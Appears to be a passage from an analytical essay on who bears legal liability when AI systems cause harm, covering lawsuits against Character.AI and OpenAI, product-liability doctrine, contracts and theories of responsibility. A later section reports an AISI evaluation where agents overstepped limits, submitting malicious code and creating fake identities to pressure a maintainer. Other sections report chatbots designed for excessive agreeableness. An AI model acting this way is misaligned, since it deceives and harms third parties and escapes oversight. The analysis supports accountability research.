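Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling shows only which claims Garcia could try to prove.

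The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. The court treated it as a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about what the characters said, and also about the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to imitate human habits such as stuttering. The court reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

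A value setting is hard to classify as either design or expression. An instruction to sound human is a design choice, even if it is only a sentence in a prompt, but the reply it leads to is an expression. A claimant's lawyer would therefore want to see the prompt and base the case on the instruction.

Garcia alleged that even the characters that users write for Character.AI rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and the court accepted this for the purposes of its order. The court did not say who had written the characters Sewell talked to most, or divide responsibility between a character's author and the company. At trial, the company could have argued that a user's description caused a particular reply. To answer that, Garcia would have needed to run the character with and without the description.

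The court distinguished the app's features from the characters' words and considered whether the underlying model came from Google, but it had no evidence about which part of the system produced the replies.

The defendants also invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The court was not ready to hold that the output was speech. It drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that an algorithm written to remove a particular viewpoint carries out a person's choice, while a company that leaves the decision to a language model may have made no such choice. By that reasoning, a detailed prompt strengthens a company's argument that the output is its own speech, but it would also help a claimant prove that the company chose the behaviour.

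The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so the case never reached a jury. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give claimants false hope.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it for longer. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to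 harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

The suits rest on consumer protection laws, which forbid misleading customers. To prove deception, a state can compare OpenAI's statements about safety with ChatGPT's behaviour, without showing whether the agreeableness came from training, a system prompt or saved memories. The cause matters more when a court decides on a remedy. The states want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates. A judge could name the part to change, or do as the Munich court did and prohibit a result, leaving the company to work out how to prevent it.

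Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, comes closer to identifying a setting. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness. OpenAI probably has a version from before that month's update for comparison. The lawsuit by Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, also depends on saved memories, which can differ between users. None of these courts has decided whether the allegations are true.

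### When the company responsible can't pay

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The company mainly blamed high costs, but a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also lists "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval.

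Suppose the company has $32 million to share out, owes ordinary creditors $50 million, and is ordered by courts to pay injured users $30 million. If all claims rank equally, each creditor, including the injured users, receives 40 cents for every dollar owed. The real figure could be lower, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, or higher if the company has insurance. Bankruptcy also normally pauses lawsuits against the company.

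A buyer can often take a bankrupt company's assets free of old claims, so it could run the same model with the same prompts and owe nothing to people the model had already harmed. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character Technologies trained its own model, so it was both developer and deployer. A small deployer such as the letting company is likely to have even less money, so an injured person may also look for a supplier to sue.

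### American rules for a modified product

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, and many courts rely on them.

A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect. A product can also be defective if its maker failed to warn about a risk. The claimant must show that the missing warning caused the injury, so this claim fails if nobody would have read the warning. Makers must plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

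The supplier of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination made that product defective. In Garcia's case, the court said that Google would not have been liable just for supplying publicly available technology similar to Character.AI's. But she also alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and provided specialised computing services, and the court let that claim proceed.

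New York's highest court has developed detailed rules on manufacturers' liability for machines altered after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The manufacturer was not liable, because the machine had been safe when it left the factory. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift came with an overhead guard that owners could take off. The court let the claim go to trial because a jury could find that the manufacturer had meant people to use the forklift without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about the danger of such a change, even when the change defeats a claim that the design was defective.

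### The boiler injury in New York

Suppose the letting company rents out flats in New York, and its system prompt contains the sentence about complaints. The tenant's simplest claim is for negligence. The tenant arguably told the company about the faulty boiler by writing to its assistant, and the company did nothing. The company also deployed the assistant without testing it on a message about a boiler. Strict product liability fits less naturally, because it applies to businesses that sell or supply products, and a landlord that gives tenants a free assistant is not in the software business.

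The developer would compare the prompt to the hole in the safety gate, arguing that it supplied a model that usually warned people and that a customer's prompt undid this. The tenant would compare the prompt field to the removable guard, because the developer designed the field so that customers could change the model's behaviour. The tenant's comparison seems better for an ordinary business instruction, but worse if the customer used a trick to get past the developer's safeguards.

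The example audit would help the tenant prove that a better design was possible, because a rival's model kept warning people under the same prompt. The developer would reply that its own model also warned people when the company's sentence was left out of the prompt. The tenant could also argue that the developer should have told its customers that instructions about complaints or tone can suppress safety warnings. That claim would depend on whether the letting company would have read the notice and tested its prompt. The tenant would first have to establish that a model customers reach over the internet is a product, which is unsettled, and the Florida ruling does not bind courts in New York.

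| Method | How the alteration rules might apply | Strongest claim besides the one against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Like the cut gate, since the company changed an open-weight model without its developer's help | Against the contractor, who built the vector for this assistant |
| Reward-weighted decoding | The model is unchanged, but the software discards its warnings | Against the software firm, for not warning that it had trained the reward model only on parcels and hotels |
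| Adapter | The training service changed the model using the company's letters | Against the training service, if it took a substantial part in building the assistant |
| Weight interpolation | The company made a new model from two others | Possibly none, because the publisher gave its model away and may not count as a commercial supplier |

New York law reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault. If the damages were $600,000 and the tenant was 20 per cent at fault, the tenant would receive $480,000.

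### California's AB 316 and two federal proposals

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument much like Air Canada's. The law does not create a new right to compensation, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. In the boiler case, the letting company could not blame the assistant, but it could blame the developer's training. Evidence about the source of a behaviour therefore matters more under AB 316, because the remaining arguments are about which person or company was at fault.

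The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It mainly targets developers, but a deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused harm by substantially modifying a system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended purpose. Removing a model's safety training with an adapter looks like a substantial modification. It is less clear whether writing an ordinary instruction in a field that the developer provides for instructions would be one. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

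The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. From that description, it is unclear whether the Act would cover the boiler case. Nobody intended the assistant to leave out a warning, but the omission followed from an instruction the deployer wrote on purpose, and a court might not regard a missing warning as an action. The draft would not override stronger state laws, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

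### Who pays under the contract

A court decides what an injured person can recover and from whom. Contracts between the companies involved can then shift the cost of paying, often to a company that had little influence over the model.

Developers publish usage policies that forbid certain uses. If the letting company's instruction breaks one of these policies, the developer can close the company's account and has a stronger argument that the company was at fault. A policy against endangering people would not obviously cover a sentence about complaints, because the sentence does not mention danger.

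An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. In its business terms of November 2023, since replaced, OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, except claims that arose from a customer's own fine-tuning or customisation. Customers in turn promised to cover OpenAI if an outsider sued over an application they had built. Under terms like these, a tenant might win $100,000 from the developer because its model was badly designed, and the developer could then try to recover the money from the letting company, though it would probably recover little if the company were bankrupt.

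Suppliers also commonly limit how much customers can claim, often to the fees paid over the previous year. If the letting company pays $400 a month, it can claim at most $4,800 from the supplier, even if a hidden change to the model caused a much larger loss.

These terms bind the companies that agreed to them, but a disclaimer aimed at the tenant has much less effect. Under the Restatement, a seller of a new product generally cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for personal injury, and New York law voids lease terms that excuse a landlord's own negligence. A disclaimer can work better for financial losses, but the company has to prove its terms. Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage without giving the tribunal a copy, and lost that argument too.

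Agents can also cause losses that involve no injury. Suppose the letting company allows its assistant to book repairs and tells it to settle problems quickly. The assistant books 30 emergency plumber visits, at $450 each, to fix dripping taps. Federal law recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf if the software's actions are legally attributable to that person, so the company probably owes the plumber $13,500. A supplier's terms can also make the customer responsible for everything an agent does with the customer's account.

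That result is fair if the company's instruction caused the bookings. But if the cause was that the supplier replaced the model overnight with one that treats every leak as an emergency, the company would still owe the plumber and, under such terms, could recover little or nothing from the supplier. A better contract would require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, let the company see the records, and pay for losses from changes it did not disclose, though a firm spending $400 a month has little power to demand these terms.

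## Arguments over how to divide responsibility

Courts and contracts determine who pays under existing rules when the values set for a model cause harm, but people disagree about who ought to pay. Some argue that it should be the deployer, and others the developer, the user, whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, or everyone involved. All of these positions face the difficulty that the more people contribute to a result, the more easily each can deny responsibility for it.

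### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "many hands" problem to computers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recounts her observation that groups usually build computer systems, often with components from elsewhere, so it may be impossible to trace an outcome to one person. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site, lists the other barriers to accountability she identified: treating faults as mere "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. A letting company could use several of these barriers at once by pointing to its contractor, calling the missing gas warning a bug and blaming the AI.

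In the weight interpolation example, both parent models reliably warned tenants about gas, but the model made by mixing them often did not. The people who trained the parents can truthfully say that their models worked, and the employee who mixed them can say that both had passed a test. Each excuse is partly sound, but accepting them all would leave nobody responsible for the injury.

These excuses assume that a party is accountable only if it both knew about the risk and could control it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control. In a long supply chain, one firm may have the knowledge and another the control. A rule can still hold a firm accountable for risks it could have discovered, or hold each firm accountable for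 its own part.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result of such excuses a "nobody's fault" environment. AI agents can make it worse. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), when agents start further agents or models train other models, the question of who is accountable may never be settled.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party can't see along its supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but often nothing further. The letting company knows who sold it the reward model for calm replies, but not what instructions the raters received. The software firm that sold the reward model may not know that it now helps choose advice about boilers.

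Even if every party could be identified, assessing risk reliably would also require knowing how a model was made and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no party knows enough about both. A firm also can't tell which records to keep if it doesn't know who may later demand an explanation.

Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how far companies can see. It suggests that developers should check who their customers are and that firms should track data as it passes between them, but customer checks extend only a step or two. Reed and colleagues point out that firms often keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Disclosure rules could reveal those risks, but not a risk that nobody knows about because it arises only when two firms' components are combined.

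### The deployer answers

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a company should answer for an AI it deploys as it would for a person doing the same job. Their argument, which Schneier sets out in *AI and Liability* (2026), starts from the premise that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. A company is already liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers and bound by contracts that its human agents sign. If using AI freed the company from these duties, it would have an extra reason to replace its staff with machines.

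This is a good answer to a company that blames its software. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility between companies, because that question didn't arise in its main examples. Google both developed and deployed the search summaries that a Munich court held it liable for, and Air Canada's chatbot supplier was not a party to the case against the airline.

Cobbe and colleagues object to making companies further down the chain answer for a model's design. A deployer usually can't inspect the model or alter its training, while the firm that can do both escapes responsibility and still earns money from every request. Deployers might also respond with assurances about the model that they can't support. Cobbe and colleagues were criticizing the draft AI Act, but much of their criticism applies to compensation too.

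A defender could reply that an employer can't see inside an employee's mind either, but can choose whom to hire, test them and limit their authority. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, identifies a weakness in that comparison. Employees behave differently because they know misconduct could damage their careers, but a model has no career to lose. Liability can change a model's behaviour only if the deployer responds by installing controls in advance, such as limited permissions or human approval. Holding the deployer liable therefore prevents little harm when the deployer cannot install those controls.

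### The developer answers

The case for holding the developer responsible rests on its power and knowledge. The developer decides which behaviours its customers can change. Reed and colleagues add that the developer knows its model's limitations and common failures, while deployers are often smaller and less technically capable. Customers also depend on a large developer much more than it depends on any one of them, so it can dictate the terms of the contract. When the developer corrects a fault in the model, it protects the users of every service built on it.

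In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says some members of the European Parliament worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. In those cases the developer is running the model itself, so there may be no separate deployer to share the blame.

The developer knows much less about how customers use its model. It may know that the model gives fewer warnings when a prompt asks for calm, but not that any landlord has written such a prompt. If it had to pay for the effects of every customer's instructions, it might stop customers from changing much about the model's behavior, which would also prevent harmless uses.

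A narrower version of the position avoids this problem. The developer would answer for dangers that recur across many services, including models that drop safety warnings under ordinary instructions, and each deployer would answer for dangers specific to its own service. Someone would have to test models under typical customer prompts, which a developer can do without knowing who its customers are.

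### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply answers

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. This is meant to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low, because someone who has to pay for accidents has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

Suppose the letting company's sentence about complaints creates a 5 per cent chance each year of a €60,000 injury, an expected annual loss of €3,000. The company could test and correct its prompt for €100, or the developer could spend €200,000 training the model to keep warning people under such prompts. For one company, correcting the prompt is far cheaper. But if 10,000 deployers have written similar prompts, testing and correcting them all would cost €1 million, so training the model is cheaper. Who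 should answer for one company's prompt therefore depends on how many others have written similar ones.

Reed and colleagues propose something similar for regulation. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and "preventive capacity". Unlike Calabresi's principle, their approach is not based on cost alone.

Taken literally, the principle could even make the tenant liable, since switching off a boiler costs nothing. A defender would include the cost of discovering the danger, which is high for someone the assistant has just reassured. A harder objection to answer is that courts would have to know what each precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked, and the companies hold most of that information. Because of the accountability horizon, the cheapest avoider also may not realise in advance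 that it is the one expected to act, in which case the threat of liability won't make it act.

### Everyone answers jointly

Joint liability, which the EU's Product Liability Directive already imposes, lets an injured person collect full compensation from any responsible party. The argument for it is that several parties contributed to a single injury, the injured person can see only the nearest of them, and the companies can more easily trace what happened. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the many hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, which doesn't require fault, and for enterprise liability, which places losses on the business as a whole. Both differ from joint liability, but they also spare the injured person from having to find one guilty individual.

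A party with a small share of responsibility can end up paying everything. Suppose a court divides responsibility for a tenant's €60,000 injury between the letting company (50 per cent), the software firm (30 per cent) and the developer (20 per cent). If the letting company and the software firm are bankrupt, the developer pays €60,000 instead of €12,000. Otherwise the tenant, who did nothing wrong, would lose €48,000, though the result still seems harsh on the developer.

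Cobbe and colleagues raise a different problem, drawn from data protection law, which expects organisations that jointly control personal data to agree on who does what. They ask how this could work when the organisations may not know each other. A court can divide the compensation afterwards. Prevention is harder, because strangers can't agree in advance on who will test the assistant's gas warnings, and each may assume that another has done it. Joint liability also needs a limit, because some suppliers, such as a firm that only provides storage, have no meaningful effect on the reply.

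### Users answer for the values they choose

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues expect people to want models that fit their own preferences. They propose governing such models through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Users could choose values within limits set by others. For a tenants' assistant, the law might ban discriminatory advice and the company might require warnings about danger, while tenants choose how blunt or brief the replies are.

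The paper is about policy and does not propose a rule for compensation, but such a rule could follow from it. A tenant who chooses very short replies knows roughly what they will be like and can change the setting, so the tenant has no complaint against anyone else if the replies leave out the history of tenancy law.

But people often don't choose their settings in this sense. In Diaconescu's steering experiment, software inferred each person's values from past ratings. Even a deliberate choice can have effects the user couldn't expect, as when a preference for calm replies removes a safety warning. A choice can also harm other people, for example if a landlord tells a personal assistant to be tough and it threatens a tenant. A reasonable version of the position would make users answer only for settings they could see, understand and undo. If a tenant's choice of short replies removed the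 gas warning, whoever was responsible for maintaining the limit would answer for the failure.

Each position suits some methods better than others.

| Who answers | Handles well | Handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | System prompts, which it writes and can test | Reward-weighted decoding with a bought reward model, whose training it may never see |
| Developer | Adapters trained on its own service, where it has the examples and runs the result | Steering vectors and weight interpolation on open weights, which it can't see or stop |
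| Cheapest avoider | Steering vectors and weight interpolation, which their makers can test before use | System prompts, where either many deployers or one developer could act |
| Everyone jointly | Reward-weighted decoding, where several firms can shape each reply | Weight interpolation, where a volunteer who shared one parent model could owe the full amount |
| User | Saved instructions, which the user writes and can delete | Steering vectors, adapters or blends that software selects from the user's past behaviour |

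### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

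AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task seem impossible to complete by permitted means. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

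However, nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When Anthropic replayed the early part of the worst run, the model began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. But AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people.

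Newer Anthropic models began the attack in at most 13 per cent of replays. This suggests that better training could have helped, although AISI cautions that those models also more often mentioned that they might be in a test.

Under the deployer position, AISI is responsible because it launched the agents. The developer position holds Anthropic responsible because its training produced a model willing to deceive, though Anthropic can reply that its normal safeguards would have flagged the attack. Calabresi's principle favours holding AISI responsible for this incident, because restricting internet access would probably have cost much less than retraining a model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened access, added live monitoring and resumed most tests. For dishonesty that could recur with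 many customers, Anthropic may be the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost.

If the code had harmed someone, joint liability would have let that person claim from either organisation. The view that the user is responsible adds little here, since AISI chose the goal but not the deception. It is probably fairest for AISI to answer for failing to contain the agents and for Anthropic to answer for the model's readiness to deceive, and a good defence for one would not excuse the other.

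The parties' own accounts should not settle who is responsible. Forkast reports that in July, after Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests with another evaluator, the company blamed the test set-up and operations more than the model's alignment. That may be correct, but a developer has an interest in blaming the test, just as a tester has an interest in blaming the model. AISI and Anthropic have both sought independent reviews from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

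### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on a model's use. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and its contractors.

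On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, unconstitutional. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case.

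Liability rules, including the EU Directive, usually treat a developer's ability to change a model as a reason to hold the developer responsible. A customer that removes that ability therefore also removes one of the main grounds for holding the developer responsible for later harm. The developer would still be responsible for faults in the model at handover.

Holding the deployer responsible fits the Pentagon's wish to decide for itself how to use Claude. But it offers limited protection to people harmed by those decisions, because US law makes it hard to sue the government over military action. Holding the developer responsible, alone or jointly with the deployer, would be unfair if the harm came from a use that the developer had tried to forbid and could no longer prevent. Calabresi's principle assigns responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is often the developer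 before handover, but afterwards perhaps only the military can act.

Personalisation within bounds faces a more basic problem here, because it depends on someone having the authority to set the bounds. Anthropic believed that a supplier could impose limits stricter than the law, and the Pentagon disagreed. The court decided whether the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk, and did not settle whether a supplier could impose such limits on other customers.

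The security concern and the liability rules are easier to reconcile if the developer can correct a model with the customer's consent but cannot change it secretly. Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions show why a customer might worry about secret changes. A contract could require the developer to offer safety corrections, let the customer test each one before installing it, and use attestation to show which version is running. The developer would answer for harm from a known fault if it never offered a correction, but responsibility would pass to the customer if the customer refused one.
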